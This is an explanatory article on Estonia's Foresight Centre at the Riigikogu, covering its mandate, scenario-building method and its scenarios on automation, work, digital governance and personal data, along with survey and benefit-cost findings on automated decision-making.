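# The Estonian parliament's Foresight Centre and its studies of artificial intelligence, work and the digital state

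## What the Foresight Centre is and how it builds scenarios

The Foresight Centre (in Estonian, Arenguseire Keskus) is a think tank at the Riigikogu, Estonia's single-chamber parliament. It studies long-term developments in Estonian society and writes scenarios about them. Each scenario describes one possible future and is meant to test decisions, not to predict. The Riigikogu's *New Foresight Council elected entrepreneur Jaan Pillesaar as its Chair* lists scenarios from the Centre's first four years on the labour market, productivity, governance, pensions, the regional economy and global power relations. Artificial intelligence is not a separate subject on that list, but the Centre covers it within other subjects, such as the jobs that machines may take over and the decisions that public offices may leave to software.

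The Centre's legal basis is the *Foresight Act* (2016), which the Riigikogu passed on 14 June 2016. Tea Danilov heads the Centre and already did in 2017, when its first projects began. Finland was the model, according to *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021), a study for the OECD that draws on interviews with foresight practitioners. The Finnish parliament set up the world's first committee for the future in 1993. Several parliaments have since formed similar committees of members, but few have their own foresight research unit. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Future-focused research* (2025) describes such units in Estonia, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

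### Why a parliament wants its own think tank

Kitsing and Danilov (2017) argue in *Arvamus tuleviku kohta mõjutab praeguseid otsuseid* ("Views of the future influence present decisions") that policy begins when parties draft their election programmes, though Estonians are used to thinking of it as something the government makes. The parties that win the election form the government and carry out those programmes. Ministries have capable analysts, but each ministry mostly keeps to its own field. Ageing, migration and a return of protectionism in trade affect all the fields at once, and parliament deals with all of them.

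Another, more practical use is to give early notice of the laws a new technology will affect. Kitsing and Danilov take an example from the European Parliament's research service, which examined the "internet of things" (everyday objects fitted with sensors and a network connection). The service sorted the possible effects under seven headings, from social to demographic, and then listed the areas of law that might need work, including privacy, consumer rights and the legal status of digital platforms.

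Kitsing was the Centre's head of research at the time, so the two were making the case for their own institution. They say openly that its main mission is to give the legislature a larger part in strategic choices. Prítyi and colleagues offer some outside support, concluding that involving members of parliament, as Estonia and Finland do, can win foresight backing from across the political spectrum, though accommodating more worldviews may slow each project. The Centre's place in parliament also has a drawback. SGI's *Sensemaking*, part of an international comparison of how well countries govern themselves, notes that the Centre consults parliamentary committees but has only an implicit connection to the executive.

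### Mandate and organisation

The Act requires the Centre to identify and analyse long-term developments in Estonian society, prepare scenarios from them, distinguish the opportunities and risks, monitor whether the scenarios come true and adjust them where necessary.

The same Act closed the Estonian Development Fund, which had done the state's foresight until then. The Riigikogu had provided for the Fund in an act of 15 November 2006. According to Erik Terk, one of the Fund's two purposes was to help the state make long-term strategic decisions. The Fund also held venture capital. The Act that closed it transferred its investments to the state and to a state foundation for business and housing loans, while the assets of its monitoring work went by default to parliament's Chancellery.

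The purpose of the work changed along with its institutional home. Danilov's slides, *Arenguseire roll (teaduspõhises) poliitikakujunduses* ("The role of foresight in (science-based) policy-making"), set the two legal definitions side by side. The Fund had to assess developments in science, technology, the economy, the environment and society to find the key fields and strategic directions that would bring broad economic and social benefit. The Centre must instead describe several possible futures, including their dangers and opportunities, and come back later to check them, with no duty to identify what Estonia should back.

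The Centre belongs to the Chancellery of the Riigikogu, but the Act makes it independent in carrying out its duties and gives foresight a separate part of the Chancellery's budget. The Riigikogu redirected 200,000 euros to the Centre for 2016 from money planned for the Development Fund. A Foresight Council of five experts protects the Centre's independence. It approves the action plan, checks the spending, assesses finished studies and must consent to the hiring or dismissal of the Centre's head. The President of the Republic, the organisation of university rectors and the Academy of Sciences appoint one member each. Parliament's Economic Affairs Committee appoints a fourth and chooses the business organisation that appoints the fifth. Members of the Riigikogu and the government may not serve on the council.

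That committee has considerable influence. It has a role in filling two of the five Council seats, the Centre must coordinate the action plan with it before the Council votes, and it receives the Centre's yearly written report. The arrangement keeps sitting politicians off the Council while keeping the Centre in contact with the people it is supposed to serve.

### How a project runs

Parliamentary committees and party groups, business and research organisations, and other interested parties may propose projects, giving their reasons. The Centre gathers the proposals into an action plan with estimated costs, and work can begin once the Council approves the plan. The Centre carries out three to five projects a year, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

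According to Danilov, each project has a steering committee and an expert panel. The steering committee is made up of interested members of parliament and the officials responsible for the subject. They advise, supervise and, near the end, help identify the important decisions. The expert panel is made up of Estonian and foreign researchers, who contribute studies, review drafts and help brainstorm the scenarios. Danilov calls this a compromise between an expert-based model and a participatory one. The results should help the Riigikogu with policy five to fifteen years ahead.

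The Foresight Centre's *Our research* explains that staff start by mapping the current situation and organising existing studies, and carry out new ones only if needed. They finish by setting out scenarios and the decisions that policy-makers still have to take. For its first labour market project, in 2017 and 2018, the Centre published eight original studies on connected topics, including virtual work and international mobility, and more than twenty people contributed.

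The Centre commissions some of its work from outside firms and institutes. For example, the Centre and the Government Office jointly commissioned *Foresight Study "Data in Future Society"* from the Institute of Baltic Studies. The researchers used documents, interviews and an online survey to identify the main factors and trends, then held workshops in which people from public offices, business, universities and civil society drafted scenarios for 2035. A panel of experts checked and added to the findings throughout. The study fed into the Centre's longer-running research on the future of data freedom.

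Work on a project continues after publication, because the Act also requires monitoring. *Which Scenarios Are We Heading For?* (2020), published in the Riigikogu's journal that December, reviewed the Centre's three sets of scenarios from 2017 and 2018. It found Estonia far from the labour market scenario with open borders and rapid technological change, since the coronavirus had practically stopped movement between countries, but added that this was probably temporary. Such a review can show which way things have moved, but after two years it is hard to distinguish a change of direction from a temporary shock.

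### Deductive scenario building

The labour market scenarios illustrate the Centre's method, which Vallistu (2018), in *Tööturg 2035. Tööturu tulevikusuunad ja -stsenaariumid* ("Labour market 2035: future directions and scenarios"), calls deductive scenario building. This means choosing the few factors that are both most important and most uncertain, then deriving one scenario from each combination of their outcomes.

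An invented example shows the steps. A small coastal town has to decide whether to build a new school, which would still need to be useful in 2040. Its planners list everything that could change the number of pupils, then assess how much each factor matters and how uncertain it is. Population ageing matters, but they are fairly sure it will happen, so they assume it in every scenario. Two factors outside the town's control are both important and very uncertain: whether employers will let most office staff work from home, and whether the state will build a fast railway to the capital. The planners give each factor two opposite outcomes and combine them into four scenarios.

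| | Railway | No railway |
|---|---|---|
| **Home working is common** | Families move in from the capital and the school fills up | A few families come for the sea and the cheap houses, and pupil numbers hold steady |
| **Home working is rare** | Parents commute, and children need care until the evening train | Young adults leave and half the classrooms stand empty |

The planners then turn each cell into a short account of who lives in the town, what they need and in what order things happen. They test their decision against all four accounts. A large school suits the top left cell but is a waste of money in the bottom right one. A smaller school with room to extend it is tolerable in all four, and the planners can work this out without estimating how likely the railway is.

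The method uses few factors because each has two outcomes, so every added factor doubles the number of scenarios. Two factors give four scenarios, three give eight, and four give sixteen, which is too many to keep in mind during a committee meeting. The two-by-two grid is the usual form elsewhere too, according to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using The Future* (2025). The grid's drawback is that everything outside the two chosen factors has to be either fixed background or a detail of the story.

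Vallistu's two factors were the effect of technology on jobs and the European Union's attitude to workers from outside it. Technology here includes AI, robots, digitalisation and new business models. Some jobs disappear and others appear in every scenario, and the technology axis shows which effect is larger. For each scenario, Vallistu examined demand for labour, the spread of non-standard work, migration, risks to social protection and the prospects for growth. Not all of the Centre's projects keep to a two-by-two grid. Its governance project, for example, ended with five scenarios.

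### Why the Centre does not name the likeliest future

One reason not to rely on a single forecast is that forecasts often fail. Kitsing and Danilov make this point and observe that even careful forecasters give a range. In 2017 the Bank of England expected the British economy to grow by one to two per cent in 2019, but its published range ran from a contraction of two per cent to growth of five per cent. Kitsing and Danilov add that the actual result could still have fallen outside that range.

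Their other reason is that the future depends in part on what people decide now, so a decision can make a wanted scenario more probable. If decision-makers cannot influence the outcome, they would call the work academic futures research, not foresight. They accept that one scenario may look most likely on present information, but argue that parliament should also think through the others, which remain possible, especially if the underlying assumptions change radically. Kitsing (2018) similarly says that some of the governance scenarios may seem more probable than others, but that the set as a whole is meant to break the habit of extending the present in a straight line.

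Kitsing and Danilov's main example is the oil company Shell, which began writing scenarios in the early 1970s under Pierre Wack. Shell had considered an oil crisis before one happened in 1973, and came through it better than its competitors. It later wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union collapsed, which most Western analysts had not considered at the time. Shell's experience is good evidence that an unlikely-looking scenario can be worth the effort, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because it is one famous success and leaves out the companies that wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

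The argument also has a difficulty. If decisions make a scenario more or less likely, then scenarios have probabilities, and a parliament with a limited budget would want to know roughly what they are. It can judge a measure that works in all four scenarios without such estimates, but the scenarios alone are not enough to decide whether to fund an expensive measure that pays off in only one. The claim that the future can be steered also fits the labour market grid only partly, because Estonia controls neither the course of world technology nor the mood of the European Union. It can steer its own response within each scenario. Vallistu makes this point in warning against reading the scenarios deterministically, because much depends on where Estonians put their effort and resources.

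A scenario can therefore show what would probably follow if certain things came about, and which present choices would then look wise or foolish, but not how likely those things are. Four scenarios also cannot cover everything, because whoever picks the axes decides what is left out. The 2018 labour market grid, for example, allowed for a Europe more closed to foreign workers, but not for a virus that would stop people at the border. According to Danilov's slides, a scenario is also not yet a strategy, since someone still has to choose what to do.

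### Projects in which automation, data or AI matters

Two terms recur in the Centre's later work. Automated decision-making means decisions made by algorithms, which may follow fixed rules or use models that learn from data. It includes a program that grants a benefit whenever an application meets the legal conditions, although many people would not call that AI. The personal state (in Estonian, personaalriik) uses data about people to fit services and benefits to each person's circumstances. It is meant to make services more efficient and easier to access, but *What is the future of the personal state in Estonia?* (2024) also lists the risks of lost privacy, data leaks and unequal treatment of people with weak digital skills.

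- **2017–2018:** Labour Market 2035, four scenarios with technology's effect on jobs as one of two axes.
- **2017–2018:** Governance 2030, five scenarios for public administration and the digital state.
- **2022:** the data society, a report covered that November in The Baltic Times' *Estonia could be pioneer in EU as a data society* (2022).
- **2024:** a survey on automated decision-making.
- **2024:** the personal state, three scenarios for services and benefits that rely on personal data.
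- **2026:** a study of companies.

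## Scenarios of work, government and personal data

### Labour Market 2035

Technology is most prominent in the 2018 labour market scenarios, which combine its effect on jobs with the European Union's openness to workers from outside. Vallistu expects technology to create more jobs than it destroys if new business models, digitalisation and research spread through the world economy, and fewer if automation dominates.

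In "Talent Centre Tallinn", technology creates jobs and the borders are open. Innovative companies that sell abroad gather in Tallinn because similar companies are already there and foreign specialists are free to come. Highly skilled people work on project contracts, for themselves or remotely across borders. They earn well, and their spending on services provides work for cleaners, childminders and personal trainers. Mostly mid-skill jobs disappear, and Vallistu mentions bookkeepers and data entry clerks among those who may struggle to find new work. The economy grows fast and unemployment is low, but Tallinn pulls away from the rest of the country. Many people feel they have lost out, even if they are better off than they would be in the other scenarios.

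In "New World of Labour", the borders are closed and automation puts routine workers out of work, while companies cannot find the specialists they need to run the new equipment. Foreign-owned companies automate first because Estonian ones are short of capital. Once wages make up a smaller part of costs, foreign owners have less reason to stay and may move production closer to their customers, for example to Germany. An ageing population needs more carers, but this helps only a little if living standards do not rise. Vallistu also sees a gentler possibility, in which people stop measuring their worth by their jobs and accept a lower income in return for time with family, hobbies or community life.

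Skilled people have work in both scenarios, which differ mainly in what happens to everyone else. In the first, they find jobs in services, often insecure and badly paid, and inequality shows up in wages. In the second, they have few new jobs to move into, and inequality shows up as unemployment.

The other two scenarios mix the outcomes. In "Global Village of Migrants" (*Rändajate maailmaküla*), technology removes jobs but the borders are open. Estonian companies hire cheap labour from abroad and put off automating, until competitors elsewhere that have automated become more productive. Many Estonian companies then fail, soon after the country has taken in large numbers of low-skilled workers. In "Self-developing Estonia" (*Isearenev Eesti*), technology creates jobs but companies cannot easily recruit outside the EU. Start-ups leave for cities with more talent, and the companies that remain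 modernise slowly. Vallistu mentions AI only in this scenario, where jobs that involve AI or working alongside robots appear around the world but reach Estonia late and do little to change its employment structure.

The most concrete choices for politicians concern social protection. If fewer people have a regular employer, politicians must decide who pays the taxes that employers now pay, how to treat an income that changes from month to month, and what counts as losing a job. They must also decide how much retraining to fund. On immigration policy, "Global Village of Migrants" warns that a steady supply of cheap labour can delay investments that companies will need later.

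### Routine jobs and the evidence of 2026

The Centre expected simple routine work to disappear first. According to its report, quoted in ERR News' *Labour market need increasing for people with specific skills*, automation was already reducing the number of low-skilled routine jobs. The report added that mid-skilled jobs also tended to disappear, while new low-skilled ones appeared in other fields. Vallistu cited estimates that put the potential for automating or reorganising jobs at 64 per cent in manufacturing and 60 per cent in transport, but only 26 per cent in education.

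AI has so far spread through the Estonian economy in a different order. In their study of Estonia's use of AI for the OECD, Russo, Mollins and Rispal report that 23.4 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from about 14 per cent a year earlier. Companies used it most for marketing, sales and administration, and text-generating programs were the most common kind. AI-controlled robots and vehicles were rare, even in manufacturing. More than half of the companies in information and communication and in professional services used AI, compared with fewer than a quarter in transport and storage.

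These figures show which companies use AI, but not how many people lost their jobs to it. The economist Raul Eamets addresses jobs more directly in a 2026 opinion column, *Only those who learn to lead can compete for good jobs*. He argues that AI increasingly sorts and answers letters, prepares memos and organises documents, so employers have less need to hire new graduates for such work. He relies on an analysis by the consultancy PwC of nearly a billion online job advertisements, which found that entry-level jobs now require skills once expected of senior staff. However, the data are global, and job advertisements are a more reliable guide to what employers want than to who is out of work.

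The Centre was therefore more accurate about routine work than about low-skilled work. The tasks AI is taking over are often routine, but many of the people who used to do them have degrees. Vallistu's bookkeepers and data entry clerks fit this pattern better than factory workers do. The evidence is still limited, because neither Eamets nor Russo and colleagues count Estonian jobs lost to AI, and older kinds of machinery may still be replacing manual workers. Eamets also describes an opposite effect, in which AI lets people with less education do more complex tasks. If that effect is large, it would weaken the forecasts Vallistu cited that future jobs will require more graduates.

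### Governance 2030

The governance scenarios also date from 2018. *Future of Public Sector Governance and Digitalization* (Kitsing, 2018) distinguishes them by whether the state has little money or plenty, whether decisions are centralised, and whether the government decides quickly or after long analysis. The Centre wrote up five of the possible combinations, four of them centralised.

The technologies Kitsing discusses are online services, digital identity and the analysis of large data sets, which could help a government anticipate problems. Kitsing does not name AI. One recurring example is e-residency, the digital identity that Estonia issues to people who live abroad.

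| Scenario | Money and decisions | Use of digital technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Ad Hoc Governance** | Tight budget; fast, central decisions | Standard online services cut costs, and some have no offline alternative. A few favoured projects advance quickly |
| **Night Watchman State** | Tight budget; central decisions after analysis | Basic online services cut costs, but worries about privacy limit data collection. More people use private digital identities |
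| **Entrepreneurial State** | Plentiful money; fast, central decisions | The state combines public and private data and promotes its digital identity and e-residency worldwide |
| **Caretaker State** | Plentiful money; central decisions after analysis | The state links its own databases to prevent social problems. It shares little with companies and closes e-residency |
| **Networked Governance** | Plentiful money; local decisions after analysis | Citizens, companies and local governments use open data to create services, with uneven results |

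Each scenario has drawbacks. The Entrepreneurial State can build quickly, but it may waste money on large projects, and an economic shock could turn it into Ad Hoc Governance. The Caretaker State provides good schools and health care, but it intervenes so much in private life that people may feel they live in a police state. The Night Watchman State leaves people alone and gives them vouchers for education and care, but wealthier and better-connected families can make better use of the vouchers.

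In four of the five scenarios, the executive makes the key decisions, and in the Night Watchman State the Riigikogu also loses a third of its members. Only Networked Governance gives the Riigikogu a larger strategic role. Kitsing considered that scenario the least likely at the time because Estonia had been centralising for decades.

Kitsing presents politicians with several trade-offs, including how far to plan digital services centrally. The managers of Estonia's Tax Authority introduced the online tax return in 2000, using the banks' existing online services to identify taxpayers. The central government had no grand strategy for it and did not interfere. Giving agencies this freedom can produce good services, but it leaves gaps between agencies and creates opportunities to use public money for private benefit.

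A similar choice concerns platforms, the shared systems on which public bodies and others build services. Large central platforms tend to favour efficiency, while decentralised ones may leave citizens more room to take part. In either case Kitsing expects laws, habits and old computer systems to slow the change. Internet voting, for example, began in 2005 with 2 per cent of votes and took more than a decade to reach about a third.

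### What the Centre thought in 2020

The pandemic dominated the Centre's comparison of its scenarios with events in December 2020. *Which Scenarios Are We Heading For?* describes the situation as strikingly similar to "New World of Labour", with closed borders and a steep rise in unemployment. The Centre acknowledged that this unemployment had a different cause from that in the scenario and hoped that most of it would be short-lived. It also warned that companies were automating faster and moving their business online, which could keep unemployment above its earlier level.

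In "New World of Labour", people lose their jobs because machines replace them, and politicians restrict migration. In 2020, job losses and limits on migration were mainly caused by a virus. The outcome matched the scenario for a while, but that is little evidence that the scenario had the causes right.

On governance, the review found that the crisis had put the Night Watchman State scenario on hold and brought Estonia somewhat closer to both the Entrepreneurial State and the Caretaker State. Governments were spending heavily and deciding how far to protect people from their own choices. The Centre left open whether the cost of this spending would later force the state to shrink. It was more definite about its productivity scenarios, in which a crucial question was whether globalisation would continue. Trade wars and the disputes over the Chinese companies Huawei and TikTok had already moved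 the world economy much closer to separate regional blocs.

### Data society 2035

By 2022 the Centre was studying who would control the data that digital services depend on. In *Andmed tulevikuühiskonnas* ("Data in the future society"), Õunapuu, Olesk and colleagues (2022) built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether a few or many will control data, and whether private or public interests will drive development.

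In "Paradise of Digital Platforms", a few large companies control the data and private interests prevail. People trade their data for convenience, and the platforms become better than the state at providing further education, data-based health care and some social services. The state closes its own versions of these services and buys them from the platforms. This saves money, but the state loses access to much of the data and fears that the companies will leave if it displeases them.

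In the "Data Market" scenario, control is spread more widely, but business interests still prevail. People sell their data and file a yearly declaration showing who has used it and what they earned. Those who understand the market do well. Poorer people are under more pressure to sell, so privacy becomes something mainly wealthier people can afford.

In the "Social Agreement" scenario, control over data is also widespread, but the public interest comes first. Most people have no time to manage their own data, so they join cooperatives that negotiate for them, often to improve health care or education rather than to make money. The danger is that arguments about ethics never end and too little data is shared.

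In the "State at the Wheel" scenario, the state takes control of personal data after leaks and scandals. People no longer have to think about their data, and officials have good information for making policy. But companies depend on the state for access to data, which slows innovation and makes good connections valuable, and corruption is one of the main risks.

AI matters most in the platform scenario. Õunapuu and colleagues reason that the largest companies have the data and resources to develop AI, and that their systems will be more efficient than human labour. Using these systems eases the shortage of workers but makes decisions harder to understand. In an extreme case, the state buys law enforcement services, such as an online police officer that uses Google Maps to fine every speeding driver automatically. The study appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.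 Its scenarios differ in who controls the data AI needs, but not in how capable AI becomes.

The policy options depend on the scenario:

- **Paradise of Digital Platforms:** publish more open data, encourage people to donate data for research, and keep enough public capacity to take over critical services.
- **Data Market:** supervise the trade and set up a quick way to settle disputes out of court.
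- **Social Agreement:** use regulation and taxes to encourage cooperatives.
- **State at the Wheel:** centralise public computer systems and let people see which agencies have used their data.

Some measures would be useful in more than one scenario. Better data skills, among the public or officials, appear in all four, and a central service for managing consent appears in two. The Centre's short report on the study, *Avalik sektor andmeühiskonna eestvedajana* ("The public sector as leader of the data society"), lists seven areas for action: a long-term vision, infrastructure for exchanging data, supportive laws, open data, digitally capable companies, data skills and a leading role in Europe's data economy. Companies are a weak point. In 2022 Estonia ranked first in the European Union for digital public services but only fifteenth for the digitalisation of business.

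### Three versions of the personal state

The 2024 scenarios deal more narrowly with what the state itself should do with people's data. *Milline on personaalriigi tulevik Eestis?* ("What is the future of the personal state in Estonia?"; Koppel, 2024) derives them from four factors: social inequality, the law and how courts and officials apply it, the state's finances, and public trust in the state. The Centre wrote three scenarios in which different pressures dominate, rather than combining the factors in a grid.

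"Available solutions" starts from low trust. Data leaks and misuse have led to stricter legal practice, while different groups demand more help suited to their needs. The state adds benefits and services until the system becomes hard to navigate. To help, it extends the consent service, an existing e-service through which people let the state share their data with a named company for a named purpose. In the scenario, people can also use it to let the state analyse their data and recommend benefits. Access improves somewhat, but the system remains fragmented because some people cannot or do not want to give consent.

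In the "Limited resources" scenario, the state is short of money and ties benefits to household income per person. This is a change of principle, because Estonia now mostly assesses individuals. The state can merge several payments, such as those for children, large families and single parents, into one. But it saves less than it hoped, and people with irregular earnings cannot be sure what they will receive. Officials also have to define exactly who belongs to a household.

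"Data-based prevention" is the most ambitious of the three. In this scenario, inequality has grown, the population is ageing, and people spend too few years in good health. The state tries to act before problems become expensive, with programmes against lifestyle diseases, job loss, dropping out of school, debt and poverty. For employment, Koppel explains, the state could combine people's work histories and qualifications with data on the labour market, identify those at risk of losing their jobs, and offer them career advice and training.

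Automated analysis is central to this scenario, though Koppel does not specify how much of it would be AI. In it, health and welfare costs fall in the long run and people stay in the labour market longer. Some worry that young people will become less able to run their own lives, and older people miss dealing with officials in person. Accountability is also a problem, because private companies own much of the software and can keep its workings secret.

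### Consent or a law that covers everyone

Proactive services raise the choice between consent and a general legal basis. A person usually has to apply for a benefit, and the application starts the analysis of their data. In a proactive service, a state agency analyses the data first, concludes that someone qualifies, and makes an offer that the person can accept or decline. Because the person has not yet applied, the agency needs another source of permission for the analysis, which can be the person's earlier consent or a law that applies to everyone.

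Consent lets people decide whether the state may analyse their data and for what purpose, and they can change their minds. Koppel also considers it the strongest legal basis for proactive services. However, consents are complicated to manage, and the state has to run a second system for everyone who has not given one. People with weak digital skills may miss out, although some of them may need the help most.

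A general law avoids these gaps. It lets the state look for risks across the whole population, which makes prevention more effective, and nobody has to understand a consent form to receive an offer. But it may seriously infringe fundamental rights, since the state would analyse the data of people who never asked for anything. Koppel therefore calls for carefully checking whether the law is constitutional and for using technology that protects privacy, some of which is still being developed. European data protection law would also give people the right to know that the state is profiling them, what data it uses and what the consequences may be.

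Koppel argues that parliament can pass a general law where the public interest clearly outweighs the intrusion, and that the state should ask for consent in other cases. This is sensible, but parliament still has the difficult task of judging how much public interest is enough.

The purpose of a service also limits the choice. Income-tested benefits would work badly on consent alone, because households that stood to lose money would have a reason to refuse. Prevention leaves more room for compromise. In "Data-based prevention", people can use a data tracker to see what the state does with their data and forbid uses they dislike. If that right works in practice, the dispute is largely about whether people have to opt in or opt out.

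### Advanced AI

None of these scenario sets is devoted to advanced AI. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, treats AI capability as an uncertainty. In its five scenarios, progress slows, continues, or accelerates until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A similar set would let the Riigikogu test whether retraining and income-tested benefits would still be adequate if AI could do most office work, and consider what the state should do if AI systems did not act as intended.

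## Surveys, benefit estimates and company data

The scenarios rest on assumptions that researchers can check. A personal state needs accurate household data and a public that accepts automated decisions, and some of the labour market scenarios assume that technology makes companies more productive. Between 2024 and 2026 the Centre published survey results, cost estimates and company data relevant to these assumptions. Most of this work concerns automation in general, of which AI is only a part.

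### Attitudes in Estonia, Sweden and Germany

In July 2024 the Centre published a short report on how ready Estonians were for automated decisions in the public sector. AM's *Raport* (2024), an article on an Estonian technology news site, presented the findings as support for AI in state services. Estonians rated the suitability of automated decision-making for public administration at 2.5, compared with 2.2 in Sweden and Germany. Half of them expected it to save time and money. Awareness of automated systems scored only 1.6, on a scale that AM gave as 1 to 5.

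AM did not give the scale for suitability, so a score of 2.5 is hard to interpret. The figures appear to come from the survey behind Kaun, Larsson and Masso's *Automation scenarios* (2024), which covered the same three countries and also measured suitability and awareness. The market research company Kantar Sifo surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, all aged 18 to 75, between 18 October and 9 November 2021. The Estonian sample included 500 extra people so that it would represent both Estonian and Russian speakers.

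The suitability score is the average answer to questions about whether automated decisions would suit six settings, including state administration, municipal administration, school supervision and health care. Answers ran from 1 ("totally disagree") to 5 ("totally agree"), so 3 is neutral and 2.5 leans towards disagreement. Estonians had fewer doubts than Swedes and Germans, but on average they did not support automated decisions. This is consistent with half of them expecting savings, because a person can think software is cheaper than an official and still prefer the official.

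The awareness score also needs correcting, because Kaun and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 3, where 2 means "somewhat aware". A score of 1.6 is low on that scale, but not as low as it would be on a scale of 1 to 5. The questions were about people's rights over the data they provide, so the score shows little about whether Estonians understand how automated systems work. Södertörn University, where Kaun is a professor, likewise reported in a press release that people in the three countries generally do not know these rights. The university described both Estonians and Swedes as more positive about automation than Germans, whereas the Centre's figures put Sweden level with Germany.

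According to AM, about a third of respondents could not or would not choose a view. Nearly 30 per cent belonged to a group that knew its data rights well and had little trust in public institutions. Together with the half who expected savings, these shares exceed 100 per cent, so they cannot be separate parts of one sample. With so many people giving no view, opinion could still move either way as people gain experience of such decisions.

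The survey also described three invented cases. In the first, a 20-item questionnaire sorts job seekers into groups that receive different training and support. In the second, software uses a family's history, income, education and neighbourhood to calculate the risk that a child will come to harm, and the score can trigger a visit from social workers. In the third, the police stop, search and question anyone whom a facial recognition system matches to a database, although the system makes many false matches. Respondents rated each case from 1 to 4, so 2.5 was the neutral point.

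| Case | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting job seekers** | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| **Predicting harm to children** | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| **Facial recognition by police** | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Estonians were the most positive of the three about facial recognition and the least positive about sorting job seekers. The differences between countries are all small, but they show that Estonians are not simply keener on automation than other Europeans. The job-seeker case is also the closest to the Centre's prevention scenario, though it involves people who are already unemployed, not people at risk of losing their jobs.

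Danilov attributed the Estonian scores to a general trust in technology and the digital state. Kaun and colleagues found that people with more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to be more sceptical of the three cases, which complicates this explanation. However, their statistical model compares people who find automation equally suitable. Trust may still make people more likely to find it suitable in the first place, so both accounts can be right.

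Danilov's comments were more cautious than the headline. She said that the state has yet to earn this support, and that people must be able to understand automated decisions, explain their circumstances and contest the result. The survey results also call for caution, because only 15 per cent of the Estonians invited took part, and people who join online panels may be more comfortable with digital services than the rest of the population. The answers were almost three years old when the Centre published its report, and they predate ChatGPT by a year.

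### What people want from personalised services

For its work on the personal state, the Centre used a survey by the polling company Norstat that asked Estonian residents about six ways of fitting services and benefits to individuals. Koppel reports that 71 per cent found individual advice acceptable, 62 per cent accepted a wider choice of services, 60 per cent accepted help that the state offers when a risk appears, and half accepted benefits that depend on income. A "citizen account", which would let people spend part of their taxes on private education or health care while the state provided less, had 38 per cent support, and automatic decisions had 30 per cent.

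A headline about Estonians supporting AI in state services is hard to reconcile with that last figure. The survey results themselves conflict much less, because a suitability score below the neutral point and an acceptance rate of 30 per cent both fall well short of general support. The first survey's favourable finding was that Estonians were less doubtful than Swedes and Germans, which a survey of Estonia alone cannot confirm or contradict.

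The 60 per cent who accept preventive help are harder to explain, because such help relies on the state analysing people's data before they apply, probably with software. People may mind the analysis less than the loss of a human decision, since they can still turn down an offer. The wording of the options may also explain the result, because "help when a risk appears" describes a benefit, while "automatic decisions" describes only a method.

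Only 22 per cent of pupils and students accepted automation, compared with 33 per cent of pensioners. The share was also 33 per cent among managers, and 24 per cent among manual workers.

Forty-three per cent of respondents had high trust in the state to use personal data safely and ethically, 27 per cent considered the situation satisfactory and 30 per cent did not trust the state. Twenty per cent knew how the state uses their data, and 51 per cent did not. At least 23 per cent therefore had high trust in the state without knowing how it uses their data, which fits Danilov's description of support given in advance.

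People are more willing to share data for their own benefit than for the state's. About 78 per cent would share data if they benefited personally and the process was clear, and 75 per cent would if strict rules kept the data secure. Only 34 per cent would do so to help the state cut costs. Saving the state money would therefore be one of the least persuasive arguments a government could use to promote the personal state.

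The survey also asked how much people were comfortable sharing at present:

- **Nothing:** 8 per cent.
- **Anonymous data only:** 16 per cent.
- **Basic details such as name, address and workplace:** 35 per cent.
- **Sensitive data too, such as health or religion:** 22 per cent.
- **Other data as well, such as location or household:** 18 per cent.

The last category matters for benefits because the state cannot judge a family's needs fairly without knowing who lives in the household. Koppel concludes that many people have already reached the limit of what they are comfortable with, so the state should focus on using the data it has more widely and safely.

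Koppel's article does not give the sample size, the dates of the survey or the exact questions. The gap between 30 and 71 per cent is too wide to be due to chance in a national survey of normal size. The figures for smaller groups, such as students, are less certain.

### What automatic benefits would cost

In 2024 a team from the consultancy Civitta and the think tank Praxis estimated for the Centre how changes to benefits would affect public spending, poverty and inequality. The report, by Arrak and colleagues, covers family benefits, poverty relief and health-related benefits. Koppel summarises the results.

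The clearest example is the subsistence benefit, a payment for the poorest households. Households now have to apply for it, and only 34 per cent of those that qualify receive it, or nearly 19,000 out of about 55,500. If the state used its data to find every household that qualifies and paid them automatically, 36,518 more would receive the benefit. Spending would rise by 96.8 million euros a year, or about 220 euros a month for each additional household.

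Paying subsistence benefit automatically would cost the state more because it now saves money whenever a poor household does not apply. Abolishing the flat-rate unemployment allowance and telling people in need to apply for subsistence benefit would save an estimated 56 million euros. It would also raise relative poverty by 0.4 percentage points, with single parents and the unemployed worst affected. If the state abolished the allowance but paid subsistence benefit automatically, spending would instead rise by 49.3 million euros. According to Koppel, this version would reduce relative poverty from 19.7 to 19.2 per cent and increase the average income of the poorest tenth of households by 20 per cent.

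Income-testing would use similar data to limit benefits for people with higher incomes. The estimates suggest that this could save up to 100 million euros a year without much effect on relative poverty or inequality. The largest saving from a single measure would come from reducing child benefit for families with high earnings. A household would keep the full amount until its monthly earnings passed 3,902 euros, which was twice the average wage in 2024. It would then lose one euro of benefit for every five euros earned above that limit. A family with one child, which receives 80 euros, would therefore get nothing once it earned 4,302 euros.

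| Change | Effect on recipients | Yearly state spending |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay subsistence benefit automatically** | 36,518 more households | up €96.8 million |
| **Reduce child benefit above twice the average wage** | 31,940 fewer households | down €60.5 million |
| **Raise child benefit to €240, then reduce it above the same limit** | 68,242 fewer households | up €91 million |
| **End the large-family allowance above three times the average wage** | 2,195 fewer households | down €11.8 million |

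As the third row shows, income-testing does not always save money, because a government may use it to pay more to families below the limit. Koppel points out that even the full 100 million euros would be less than the tax revenue from one extra per cent of economic growth. Paying subsistence benefit to everyone who qualifies would cost about the same amount extra. A government could in principle cover that cost with the savings from income-testing, but it could not present automation as a saving in itself.

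None of this requires machine learning, because a program can decide whether a household qualifies by establishing who belongs to it, adding up their incomes and comparing the total with a limit set in law. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) defines an AI solution as one based on an algorithm that is autonomous and capable of learning, which excludes programs that apply fixed rules. Learning models would be more useful for predictions, such as who is likely to lose a job next year.

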